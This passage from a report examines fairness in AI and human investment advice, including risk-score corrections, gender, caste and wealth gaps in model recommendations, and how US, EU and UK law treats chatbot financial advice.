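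We can't tell from one answer which of these is true. The argument for discounting the answer is that, across many clients, an estimate that allows for noise will be closer to people's real attitudes than their answers are. Critics could object that it is up to clients to say how much risk they are willing to take, and that using age, income and wealth to revise what they say confuses their ability to bear losses (risk capacity) with their willingness to take risk (risk tolerance).

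Bakshi and colleagues criticise the warning for pulling clients towards a generic portfolio instead of towards what their own circumstances predict. The statistical correction avoids that problem but still overrides what clients say. Suppose a client refuses all risk (level 1) but has circumstances that predict average risk (level 2). The formula gives an estimate of 1.67, two-thirds of the way from the client's answer to the predicted level. The models usually add 20 to 29 points of stocks per level, so the correction would add 13 to 19 points, about as much as the warning did.

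There are good reasons to recommend some stocks to a cautious client, especially a young one with a secure job. An adviser can explain those reasons, which concern future earnings and the cost of staying out of the market, and let the client decide. If the adviser instead quietly treats an answer of "none" as "probably a little", the client has no chance to disagree. Bakshi and colleagues recommend that any company that discounts clients' answers calculate the adjustment separately, where others can check it, and be able to explain it to the client.

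The research measured recommendations, not what happened to anyone's money, so we don't know how much the unstable advice costs people. The harm would depend on how often clients ask again and whether they act each time. Someone who asks once and keeps the portfolio for decades may be affected by a single careless answer for all that time. Someone who asks every year might trade back and forth, or might end up near the average of their answers. Bakshi and colleagues suggest using that average to estimate a returning client's attitude.

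## Which differences are unfair

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both say they will accept no financial risk. An adviser who treats such answers as unreliable and relies more on age would put more of the younger client's money in stocks. Across many clients, this might bring the advice closer to what people really want, but two people who gave the same answer would get different portfolios. Whether that is unfair depends on the test, and there are three reasonable ones:

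- Equal treatment: clients with the same aims, time horizon, resources and attitude to risk get the same advice.
- Equal quality: the advice is about as accurate and as stable for one group of clients as for another.
- Wealth gaps: the advice doesn't make people who have less fall further behind.

A difference can fail all three and still be legal, since discrimination law covers only some characteristics.

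### Equal treatment

Agliata and Hasso's *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* treats risk tolerance, investment horizon, goal and income as proper reasons for different advice, and gender and ethnicity as improper ones. It treats age, marital status and employment as details that could be relevant in some cases.

Age matters mostly because it helps predict a client's future earnings and time horizon. Two retirees with the same savings, pension, spending plans and time horizon should therefore get the same portfolio, even if one is 60 and the other is 70.

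A rich client and a poor one can fairly get different portfolios because their savings are a resource. Their attitude to risk is a separate fact. If both say they would take average risks, a model that rates the poorer client as less tolerant of risk has replaced that client's answer with a guess. In Cho and colleagues' persona experiment, the prompt didn't state the investor's attitude to risk, so the models' ratings had to be guesses. An adviser who saw only the resulting score couldn't tell whether it was a guess or based on the investor's own answer.

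Under this test, a client's investing experience matters only if it affects their attitude, which could justify a small, temporary difference in advice. Otherwise, a beginner and an expert who match on everything else should hold the same share of their money in a diversified stock fund.

The test also depends on what the adviser counts as a resource. A civil servant and a stockbroker, both 45, might give identical answers on a form that asks about savings and salary but not about job security. The broker's pay probably follows the stock market, so under life-cycle theory she should hold a smaller share of her savings in stocks than the civil servant, and recommending the same portfolio to both would be unfair to one of them.

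### Equal accuracy and stability

A model's advice to a group can be right on average even when it is wrong for nearly every member. Suppose half of all beginners should hold 40% in stocks and the other half 80%, and a model recommends 60% to all of them. The average error is zero, but the recommendation is off by 20 percentage points for every beginner. If the same model gets within 5 points for each expert, it gives experts much better advice, even though it doesn't recommend too little stock to either group on average.

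Human advisers make this kind of mistake too. *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice*, by Eyting, Hett and colleagues, reports that advisers rely too much on group stereotypes and too little on the client's own risk preferences. Professional experience and individual risk assessments reduce the problem.

Younger clients get the least stable advice. In Bakshi and colleagues' audit, two answers to the same client differed about twice as much for clients under 40 as for those over 60. Poorer clients also got less stable advice, though largely because they were younger.

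Accuracy is harder to compare because planning norms disagree about the correct equity share for each client. Judged by life-cycle theory, GPT-5.2's advice appears least accurate for people in their twenties, but the theory leaves out much of the reason for keeping an emergency fund. Researchers appear not to have compared accuracy or stability between beginners and experienced investors.

### Wealth gaps over thirty years

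Small differences in the equity share compound over time. If stocks earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, holding 10 points less in stocks lowers the expected return by 0.5 points a year. The table shows how $10,000 grows over 30 years if the client with the higher equity share earns 5% a year.

| Equity share | Yearly return | Value after 30 years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
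| Full share throughout | 5% | $43,219 | – |
| 2 points lower | 4.9% | $42,001 | $1,218 |
| 10 points lower for five years only | 4.5%, then 5% | $42,200 | $1,019 |
| 10 points lower throughout | 4.5% | $37,453 | $5,766 |
| 20 points lower throughout | 4% | $32,434 | $10,785 |

Advising older clients to hold less in stocks does little to widen lifetime wealth gaps, because nearly everyone who is young now will be old later. Giving the same advice to poorer clients can widen those gaps a great deal. If a client with $100,000 earns 5% a year and one with $10,000 earns 4.5%, the richer client goes from having 10 times as much to having 11.5 times as much after 30 years. If both earn 5%, the ratio stays at 10, but the gap in dollars still grows from $90,000 to about $389,000. Whether advice widens the gap is therefore a sensible test of fairness only for relative wealth, since even identical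 advice can widen the gap in dollars.

The shortfall depends on the assumed returns. AQR forecast a 1.9-point advantage for stocks, which would reduce the cost of holding 10 points less in stocks from $5,766 to about $2,300. Baeckström and Matkovskyy assume a much larger advantage, based on a very good decade for stocks. In their calculation, moving down one portfolio step, which means holding about 11 points less in stocks, lowers returns by roughly one percentage point a year.

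The table also leaves out risk. In Merton's model, an investor without wages who moves from one equity share to a higher one gains

extra return − ½ × risk aversion × variance × (new share² − old share²)

With the risk aversion of 5 and variance of 0.0324 from the earlier examples, going from 10% to 20% in stocks adds 0.5 points a year in expected return, which is worth about 0.26 points to the investor after accounting for risk. Going from 50% to 60% leaves the same investor worse off by 0.39 points a year, even though she can expect to end up richer. A worker with secure future pay can hold much more in stocks before adding to them leaves her worse off.

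The table also doesn't account for people who sell in a crash. A client with 60% in stocks who sells them all and stays out for a year gives up an expected 3% of the portfolio, as much as holding 10 percentage points more in stocks would be expected to add over six years. The cost is higher if prices recover before the client buys back in.

### Where the tests conflict

For workers with secure jobs, equal treatment and the wealth-gap test can lead to the same advice. Under life-cycle theory, if two such workers have the same future earnings, the one with less savings holds a higher share of equities, which should narrow the relative wealth gap between them over time.

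The tests conflict for retirees who live off their savings. In the earlier example of a spending floor that requires $150,000, a retiree with $200,000 should hold 8% in stocks and one with $1 million should hold 26%. Equal treatment allows this difference because their resources differ. But the richer retiree's expected return is about 0.9 percentage points a year higher, so the wealth gap widens. An adviser could prevent that only by risking money the poorer retiree needs for rent.

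Equal quality can also conflict with equal treatment. Bakshi and colleagues' formula for unreliable answers moves each client's answer towards the one that facts such as age and income predict. Suppose two clients both say they would take no risk, which is level 1, but the facts predict level 2 for the younger and 1.5 for the older. The formula estimates their attitudes at 1.67 and 1.33. Given how strongly the models respond to each level, the younger client would hold 7 to 10 percentage points more in stocks, although both gave the same answer.

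Equal treatment is the best starting point for advice to one person, because a client shouldn't have to take unsuitable risk to improve a statistic about a group. The wealth-gap test is more useful for checking thousands of recommendations. If a model consistently recommends less stock to poorer clients, someone should check whether their rent and debts explain the difference or whether it comes from an unsupported assumption that they dislike risk.

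### Lower risk scores for poorer and less experienced clients

Poorer clients may have to sell stocks when prices are low. Suppose a woman has $9,000, all in stocks. Stocks fall by a third, she loses her job, and she sells $4,000 of the remaining $6,000 to pay her bills. When prices return to their old level, she has $3,000. If she had kept $4,000 in cash and only $5,000 in stocks, she could have paid the same bills and ended up with $5,000. Evidence cited by Scott, Shoven and colleagues suggests that low earners' wages follow the stock market more closely than other people's do, which would make the danger greater for them.

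A bad first year could drive beginners out of the market for good. Since staying out of stocks is costly, a modest equity share that a beginner keeps may be better than a high one that they sell in fear.

However, low scores reduce growth for the people who have least. An investor who holds 20 percentage points less in stocks throughout the 30 years in the table ends up with a quarter less money. A low score also applies to all of a client's savings, including pension money that they can't use for rent, so the argument about forced selling is weak for that money.

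A cautious portfolio that an adviser means to be temporary can easily become permanent. Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, followed members of four Italian pension funds who could switch between four types of investment at any time, usually online. For each type, at least 87% of the members who started in it were in it ten years later. A beginner who starts with a cautious portfolio may therefore still have it long after becoming experienced.

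There is a strong case for protecting clients, but it justifies a cash reserve more than a low risk score. Suppose a client with $10,000 keeps $4,000 for emergencies and puts 80% of the rest in stocks, so that stocks make up 48% of her savings. If her savings grow to $30,000 and the reserve stays the same, that share rises to 69%. A low risk score might keep it at 40% however much she saved. For beginners, the adviser could set a date at the outset for raising the share in stocks. In the table, five years of caution cost about $1,000, compared with almost $5,800 for thirty years.

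### Gender as a yardstick

Language models can give men and women different financial advice even when gender gives no planning reason for a difference. In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave 33 widely used models from five companies prompts that differed only in whether they used the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds than men. The gap appeared across companies, model generations and levels of model complexity.

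At a 5-point premium, a woman who holds 1.8 points less in stocks loses about $1,100 on $10,000 over 30 years. The loss is modest, but she gets nothing in return unless the lower risk happens to suit her. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, prompts from less financially literate people lowered the equity share by a similar amount, 1.64 points. The portfolios implied by Cho and colleagues' scores for average and above-average wealth differ by far more, at least 20 points. But the size of a difference doesn't prove that there is a planning reason for it, because stereotypes about wealth may be stronger than those about gender.

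More information about the investor shrank the gender gap but did not eliminate it. This is consistent with models filling in missing facts with what they associate with a group. In the Bond University experiment, where every prompt gave the client's risk tolerance, horizon, goal and income, only Claude responded clearly to gender, and it recommended riskier portfolios to women. A small average difference can also hide large differences in single conversations, such as the 45-point gap in bonds between families of different races in the test of seven chatbots.

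The way researchers set the task can even reverse a result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for financial help, based on templates that people had written and checked against real GoFundMe campaigns. Models favoured minorities when they rated one request at a time but penalised some groups when they ranked requests side by side. The stated cause of a person's need mattered about ten times as much as race or gender. These were appeals for money, not investment questions, but the results suggest caution about applying the findings of a label test to a different task. Rating one request at a time is closer to a person asking a chatbot for advice than to a firm using a model to rank its clients.

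In an early study from 2024, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav, in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, suggested gender through occupation instead of stating it. They sent GPT-4 six prompts 400 times each. Every prompt came from a 30-year-old with $150,000 to invest, and each pair of jobs had the same income:

- a preschool teacher and a construction worker on $41,000;
- a registered nurse and a web developer on $76,000;
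- a nurse practitioner and an engineering manager on $110,000.

The advice was less risky, simpler and more patronising for people in the jobs that GPT-4 associated with women. The study design can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of the job itself. Still, the differences between the jobs don't obviously justify the difference in risk. A nurse's pay is probably steadier than a construction worker's or a web developer's, and under life-cycle theory, steadier pay is a reason to hold more in stocks.

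### Longer lives and lower pay

Women live longer than men on average and earn less, and either fact might seem to justify different advice. Lower earnings do justify it for some clients. In Curi and colleagues' data, women earned about 15% less than men when they joined a pension fund. If the older worker in the earlier examples, with $500,000 saved, had future earnings worth 15% less than $250,000, his equity share would fall from 46% to 44%. This drop is slightly larger than the gap Foltyn and Olsson found.

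With the same cut in earnings, the young worker with $50,000 saved should still put all her savings in stocks. There would also be no gap if a woman's savings were lower by the same percentage as her future earnings, because the share to hold in stocks depends on the ratio between them.

A longer life can raise or lower the equity share. It makes a lifetime pension more valuable, which is a reason to hold more in stocks. But a retiree without a pension needs more money to guarantee a minimum income for longer. If that raised the $150,000 floor by a tenth, the equity share of someone with $200,000 would fall from 8% to 5%, and that of someone with $1 million by less than half a percentage point.

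A small gender gap in advice could be reasonable for some clients if the adviser knew nothing else about them. Relying on gender would still be a poor way to advise anyone, because the adviser can ask about pay and pensions. If a man and a woman give the same answers, differences in average pay don't justify giving them different advice. Life expectancy remains relevant for a few retirees, but their health and family history would usually be a better guide than gender.

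### Gender, caste and imagined wealth in India

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) seems to show much larger gaps in a much larger set of 31,734 replies from GPT-4o. The profiles varied by gender, age, education, employment and, in parts of the dataset, caste, district or whether the person lived in a town. They didn't mention income or savings, so GPT-4o estimated each person's finances, gave advice and then estimated the finances after the advice.

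Before giving any advice, GPT-4o guessed clients' income, savings and other wealth. These guesses added up to an average of 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for otherwise identical women, a gap of 60%. But the median was 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, a gap of 8%. The large average gap comes from older profiles. GPT-4o's total was 362,300 rupees higher for men than for women at age 70, but slightly lower for men at 18, 25 and 30.

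In Mahajan's study, every profile that named the person's district was of a 25-year-old, and at that age there was almost no gender gap to reduce. Among 25-year-olds, men's estimated resources after the advice were 3.6% higher than women's without a district and 7.9% higher with one. This undermines one of Mahajan's main conclusions, that naming the district sharply reduces the gender gap.

The caste results compare people of the same ages. Indian law lists several disadvantaged groups, including the Scheduled Castes, whose members were once treated as "untouchable". After the advice, GPT-4o estimated 114,000 rupees less for members of the Scheduled Castes than for people in the General category, who belong to none of the listed groups. Over three-quarters of that gap was already in its guesses about the two groups' starting finances. When a profile didn't mention caste, the guesses were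 about the same as for the General category.

GPT-4o also guessed higher amounts of money for people in richer states, and the gender gap after advice was more than four times as large among employed people as among the unemployed. Such guesses may roughly match Indian averages. They become unfair if the model bases its advice on them when it could ask the client, or keeps using them after the client has stated their savings. The dataset can't show whether that happens, because none of its profiles include savings.

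Some of the advice itself differed between men and women. In the part of the dataset that included districts, 43% of replies to men and 34% of replies to women contained words such as "stock", "equity" or "crypto". The difference was 7 percentage points in the part that varied caste, and 4 points in the smallest part, which left out caste and district. The 4-point difference could be chance. These counts don't separate recommendations from warnings.

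Mahajan then had a language model judge whether each pair of replies was biased. In the gender-only part, it labelled 94% to 98% of pairs biased, depending on the subgroup. These rates are hard to interpret without pairs in which both replies went to men or both to women. If the judge also labelled most of those pairs biased, the high rates would be very weak evidence of gender bias. GPT-4o writes a different reply each time, and a judge looking for bias can mistake ordinary variation for it. In one example of a gendered difference, the reply to a man tells him to make sure his estate planning is in order, while the reply to a woman tells her to consider consulting a legal adviser about hers. People who checked 200 of the judgements agreed with 97% of them, but their agreement doesn't show that gender caused the differences.

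### Bias among human pension advisers

Human advisers can be far more biased than the models Foltyn and Olsson tested. Curi and colleagues surveyed 196 pension advisers in northern Italy, who earn a fixed fee per consultation and no commission. Each read about a 25-year-old with a permanent job and €1,700 a month after tax, called either Anna or Christian. Of those who read about Christian, 73% recommended a fund invested mainly in stocks, compared with 48% of those who read about Anna. They recommended similar monthly contributions for both.

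The advisers' beliefs about the clients don't explain the gap. They rated Anna's willingness to take risks at 5.3 out of 10 and Christian's at 5.1, and expected about the same financial knowledge from both. Real women in these funds were also less likely than men to withdraw money early, so a shorter investment horizon can't be the reason.

By Curi and colleagues' figures, women who followed this advice would retire with about 12% less than men. The paper reports the loss as 13.4%, but that is how much more men would have than women. By comparison, someone who saved a fixed amount every year for 40 years with 1.8 percentage points less of their savings in stocks would end up with about 2% less, assuming stocks return 5 percentage points a year more than the alternative. The comparison is rough, because the Italian advisers had only four types of fund to choose from and knew very little about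 the client.

*Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (2025) used data from 27,000 meetings between human advisers and clients at a large German bank. Advisers recommended expensive in-house funds to women more often and gave them fewer fee rebates, apparently because they took gender as a sign of financial sophistication. Women at the bank did have lower financial literacy on average, but a well-informed woman would still have paid more because of that assumption. Giving all beginners low risk scores similarly judges individuals by their group.

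An earlier audit, *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2024), found that advisers encouraged women to hold more liquid assets and discouraged them from buying international or actively managed funds. The advice against actively managed funds may have been good, since it helped women avoid the fees. Curi and colleagues also cite an experiment by d'Astous, Gemmo and Michaud, which used fictional clients and found no meaningful gender difference.

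The Italian bias was easy to reduce. Curi and colleagues told a random half of the advisers that an earlier survey had found a gender gap in recommendations, and those advisers then treated a second client the same whether the client was a man or a woman. All the advisers had been told this by the end of the survey. Over the next five months, the share of real female clients who chose mainly stocks after a consultation rose from 31% to 38%, while the men's share stayed at about 46%. The researchers estimate that the gender gap in real choices shrank by about 60%, and they found no similar drop in earlier years.

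Developers could put the same information in a model's instructions. But when Bakshi and colleagues warned models about unreliable risk answers, the advice to all clients moved towards a similar middle portfolio. Researchers would need to check that a warning about gender closes the gap without making the advice less responsive to each client's circumstances.

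## What the law requires of automated advice

The same recommendation from the same language model can be regulated investment advice in one app and not in another. Financial regulators supervise companies that are in the business of giving advice, and require them to be able to justify what they recommend to each client. Companies outside the rules have no such duty, even if their answers are unfair. A person's protection therefore depends mostly on who runs the service and what they built it to do. Whether advice may vary with age, wealth or experience is a separate question, partly for discrimination law.

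### When an answer counts as investment advice

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Advisers normally have to register and owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means acting in the client's best interest. In a 1987 release, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated a recommendation to put certain percentages of a client's money into particular types of fund as specific investment advice. On that reading, an answer such as "hold 20% in stocks" could count as investment advice even though it names no product.

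The Act excludes newspapers and other genuine publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters because they gave every reader the same impersonal advice. A chatbot's answer to someone who has typed in her age and savings is personal, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover the chatbot's developer. The developer has a better argument that it isn't "in the business of advising", since it sells a general tool and investing is a small part of what people use it for. But the SEC staff treated giving specific advice more than rarely as one sign of being in that business, and a popular chatbot gives such advice many times a day.

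In early 2026 the SEC still treated how the law applies to AI advice as an open question. Brian Daly, who heads its investment management division, asked in a speech whether an AI agent's output is marketing material or investment advice, and whether an AI system might itself have to register, according to the law firm Proskauer. Daly also said that worries about liability were slowing the use of AI in investment management but "should not be insurmountable", according to another law firm, Orrick (2026).

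Under a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends a security or an investment strategy to an ordinary customer must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that customer's best interest. The rule doesn't apply to a chatbot developer that isn't a broker. The compliance consultancy InnReg explains that the SEC has no dedicated rule for AI and applies these older laws to firms that use it.

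EU law defines investment advice more narrowly. Under MiFID II, the main EU directive on investment services, it means a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. An implementing regulation limits this to recommendations about a particular instrument, such as a named share or fund, that the adviser presents as suitable for the person or bases on their circumstances. "20% in stocks" on its own falls outside the definition, even if a human adviser wrote it. An answer that named an index fund would come much closer to meeting it. The directive also exempts people who give advice in the course of another professional activity and don't charge specifically for it. That exemption fits accountants and lawyers, but it is unclear whether it fits a company that sells chatbot subscriptions.

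For advice to be regulated in Britain, it must also concern a particular investment, and the company must give it "by way of business". *The Mills Review*, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, explains this as meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. In a March 2026 report on the limits of its powers, the FCA took the position that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude aren't set up to give financial advice, and that their users aren't receiving regulated advice. A model deployed specifically to give such advice would probably need authorisation.

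Some lawyers doubt that this distinction is sound. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". Charlotte Hill, quoted in Katten's *Charlotte Hill discusses FCA findings on young investors*, says that the analysis depends on a tool's function, not its technology, though she considers a general chatbot very different from a service built to give advice. If function is the test, the developer's purpose is a weak basis for the distinction. The chatbots that Winder and colleagues tested named particular investments for a described client, which is most of what the definition of advice requires. The FCA's position looks stronger on the "by way of business" test, because developers charge for a general tool. The Mills Review left the question open and recommended that the FCA consider a further review,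 within three to six months, of how that test and the advice boundary apply to chatbots.

The table compares three services that could all run on the same model.

| Service | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Unsettled | Outside the rules unless it recommends a particular investment, and unclear even then | Outside the rules in the FCA's view, which some lawyers dispute |
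| Robo-adviser (an automated service that recommends or manages a portfolio) | Registers as an adviser and owes a fiduciary duty | Needs authorisation and must check suitability | Needs authorisation, must check suitability and owes the Consumer Duty |
| Bank's assistant that recommends investments | Regulation Best Interest usually applies, through the bank's brokerage arm | The bank must check suitability | The bank gives either full advice or a lighter form of support, and owes the Consumer Duty |

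A bank's assistant that only explains how an account works isn't giving investment advice in any of the three places. Once it recommends a fund to a particular customer, the bank is answerable for statements that the model's developer might never have had to justify, even if the bank bought the model from someone else. In a statement on AI, ESMA (2024) says it expects firms to meet their MiFID II duties when they use the technology, including the duty to act in the client's best interest. ESMA adds that a firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions "irrespective of whether those decisions are taken by people or AI-based tools".

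### British rules for advice to groups

Since April 2026, British firms with the right permission have been able to offer targeted support, a new service between general information and full advice. The FCA explains that the firm defines a group of customers who share characteristics and designs a recommendation for the group, without the in-depth assessment of each person that full advice requires. The aim is to reach more people, since only about 9% of consumers get regulated advice, according to the Mills Review.

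Under targeted support, a bank might suggest the same cautious fund to everyone in their early sixties who has cash savings and has never invested. One of them may have a generous pension and another may be paying rent out of savings, which a full adviser would have to find out. Targeted support therefore makes it lawful, within limits, to give a recommendation that suits a typical 60-year-old better than the person asking. The advice is less tailored, but most of these customers would otherwise have had none.

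A bank offering the new targeted support service has to base its suggestions on the group a customer belongs to, whereas a general chatbot can use everything a person types about their pension, debts and fears. Firms complained to the Mills Review that they can't offer the personal help that unregulated chatbots can. The review suggests reconsidering the limits later if AI makes fewer errors.

Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* that rules on limited-scope advice about pensions and savings take effect on 2 June 2027. A client could then more easily get personal advice on one decision without a review of all their finances.

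### Age, wealth and experience in discrimination law

Suitability rules make different advice for different clients normal and often compulsory, but discrimination law can still restrict how advisers use a client's characteristics.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by age, sex, race and several other characteristics, but only in credit transactions. It would cover an application to borrow money to buy shares, but not a recommendation to hold 20% in stocks. No general federal law stops private firms from treating customers differently because of their age, although some states and cities have broader rules. A federal civil rights law from 1866 does bar racial discrimination in making contracts, so a firm that gave paying clients different portfolios because of their race could face a claim.

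EU directives ban discrimination by sex and by race or ethnic origin in services, including financial ones. They don't ban age discrimination in services, so the rules on age vary by country.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on uses of AI that are on its high-risk list. In private finance, the list as adopted in 2024 covers assessing people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't include investment advice, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* still gives credit and insurance as the financial examples after the 2026 amendments. A robo-adviser therefore doesn't take on these duties just by recommending portfolios, though a bank that also used AI for credit scoring would have them for the scoring. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties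 now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned companies from using AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if it materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a tool that pressed poor pensioners to buy ruinous products, but almost certainly not one that only advised them to hold too little in stocks.

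In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 bans age discrimination in services to adults but makes an exception for finance. The government guide *Equality Act 2010 and age discrimination* (2012) explains that providers may keep using age when they design, price and offer financial products. A provider that considers a client's age when assessing risk must use relevant information from a source on which it can reasonably rely. This rule plainly applies to insurers, who price by age, but it is less clear whether an investor's risk score counts as an assessment of risk. If it does, a firm could cite research on future earnings and time horizons to justify using age. It would have more trouble defending an assumption about older people that a model had picked up from its training text.

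The Equality Act applies to anyone who offers a service to the public, whether or not the FCA regulates them, so it can also cover the developer of a general chatbot. If a court decided that the chatbot wasn't a financial service, the developer couldn't rely on the Act's age exception for financial services. It could still defend different treatment by age as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act has no such general defence for treating people worse because of their sex or race.

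Medway Council's *Age factsheet* lists the Act's nine protected characteristics, and wealth and investing experience aren't among them. Few countries prohibit discrimination based on wealth, though Belgium does. A poorer client's best argument is usually indirect discrimination. If a firm gives low risk scores to people with small savings, and this puts women or an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the firm has to justify the practice.

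The FCA's Consumer Duty partly fills this gap by requiring authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the FCA's guidance, customers may be vulnerable because of low financial resilience, such as having few savings, or low capability, such as a poor grasp of financial matters. The FCA expects these customers to do as well as others. This standard is closer to the test of equal quality than to a requirement that everyone hold the same equity share, so a firm would have a problem if its tool advised beginners less accurately than experts. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* warns that firms can't assume a one-size-fits-all AI service will satisfy the Duty.

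### Who must justify 20% in stocks

Suppose a 62-year-old woman has $40,000 in savings and has never invested. A general chatbot recommends putting 20%, or $8,000, in stocks. The "100 minus age" rule would give 38%, or $15,200. The lower figure is reasonable if she will soon pay rent out of these savings, but hard to defend if she has a secure pension that covers all her needs. A regulated adviser would have to find out which situation she is in.

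In the United States, the developer would have to justify the 20% only if it counted as an investment adviser. The argument that it does is stronger than in Europe, because the SEC staff's reading covers percentages as well as named products. But the SEC has left the question open, so she can't rely on that argument. Even if she won it, she might gain little, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that clients can use the Advisers Act to cancel a contract and recover what they paid for advice, but not to claim damages for bad advice.

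In the EU, probably nobody has to justify the chatbot's answer, because it names no particular investment. If the chatbot had told her to put $8,000 into a named fund, she could argue that this was a personal recommendation, and the developer could reply that it isn't in the business of giving advice or doesn't charge specifically for it.

In the UK, the answer also falls outside regulated advice, both because it names no investment and because of the FCA's view of general chatbots. She couldn't take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman has explained that "advice" from unregulated AI platforms is outside its remit. The compensation scheme for customers of failed financial firms wouldn't help either. General consumer law might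 help, but the Mills Review cites a Law Commission finding that its effectiveness depends on the context.

Her position changes if a robo-adviser recommends a fund portfolio with 20% in stocks. The firm must then have a reason that fits her own circumstances, in all three places, and her age alone wouldn't be enough. If a British bank puts her in a targeted-support group, the bank has to justify how it designed the group and what it recommends to the group, which is much easier than justifying 20% for her. None of these firms would break the law merely by recommending less in stocks to her than to a 30-year-old.

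### What regulators have done since 2025

British regulators have been the most active on general chatbots, mainly by trying to correct misconceptions about them. In the FCA's July 2026 survey of younger investors, 44% wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and about a third expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. Older people may be no better informed. In the FCA's April survey of consumers, only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress after following a general AI tool's advice on investment options, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

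In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's head of data, asked the providers of general AI tools for clear and consistent disclaimers on financial answers, but set no deadline, EconoTimes reports. The 62-year-old could learn from a disclaimer that she has no protection, but not whether 20% is too low. Rusu also said the FCA was building six of the Mills Review's seven recommendations into its existing work. Days later another official, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not ask for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

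In November the FCA addressed AI agents, which can act for a customer as well as answer questions. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some of these products may need authorisation from the day they launch and that others may come under the rules as they change. A chatbot that recommends 20% in stocks may be outside the rules today, but its developer would find that much harder to argue if the chatbot also bought the funds.

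The SEC has recently withdrawn more proposals than it has added. In 2023 it proposed making brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that steers investors' behaviour. It withdrew that proposal, along with others, in June 2025, as *Investment Adviser Compliance* (2026) notes. Its best-known AI cases against advisers concern marketing, not whether clients got the right portfolio. In 2024 it penalised Delphia and Global Predictions for false claims about how they used AI, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Sues Money Managers for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims*.

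In February 2026, ESMA published an article on how widely European financial firms use AI, based on a 2025 survey, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 3* (2026). The article sets no rules, so the 2024 statement remains the more useful guide to what ESMA expects.

### Which audits could serve as a compliance check

In October the FCA also published examples of how firms can use AI well, which EconoTimes reports include testing results across groups of customers. The examples create no new requirements and don't set a standard test. A firm could adapt some of the experiments on language models for this testing if it tests the product its customers use, with its own instructions and questions, and not just the underlying model.

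The label test fits the legal question best for sex and race, because it changes only the protected characteristic. A firm could copy Foltyn and Olsson's design, with many repeats of each prompt. The test is less useful for age, since the law usually allows advice to differ by age and the firm has to show why its advice differed.

To check suitability, a firm needs an audit that varies many client details at once, like the one at Bond University. Such an audit can show whether, and by how much, the recommendation changes when the client has dependants or needs the money in five years. The firm would have to add savings and investing experience to the details it varies. Ross and Lo's importance shares would be weaker evidence because they don't show the direction of an effect.

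ESMA's suitability guidelines also expect firms to check that the information clients give is reliable and consistent. A firm could use Bakshi and colleagues' method of giving the model two answers from the same person to show how much the advice depends on that information. It could also keep a record of the clarifying question to show how it responded.

Compliance with the Consumer Duty is harder to test with invented clients, because beginners may get worse advice as a result of how they write. Choukhmane and colleagues come closest to testing this by comparing replies to prompts from more and less financially literate people. A bank could make the same comparison with its own customers' messages. EU firms need sensitive data to check for bias by ethnicity or health, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act widened the legal basis for some of this processing, according to Orrick.

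A firm would still need a lawyer to interpret the result. If its tool advised women to hold 1.8 percentage points less in stocks than otherwise identical men, the gap could count as sex discrimination, because British law sets no minimum size below which such discrimination is allowed. But a claimant would have to show that a slightly more cautious portfolio was worse treatment, and that could depend on how the market performed afterwards.
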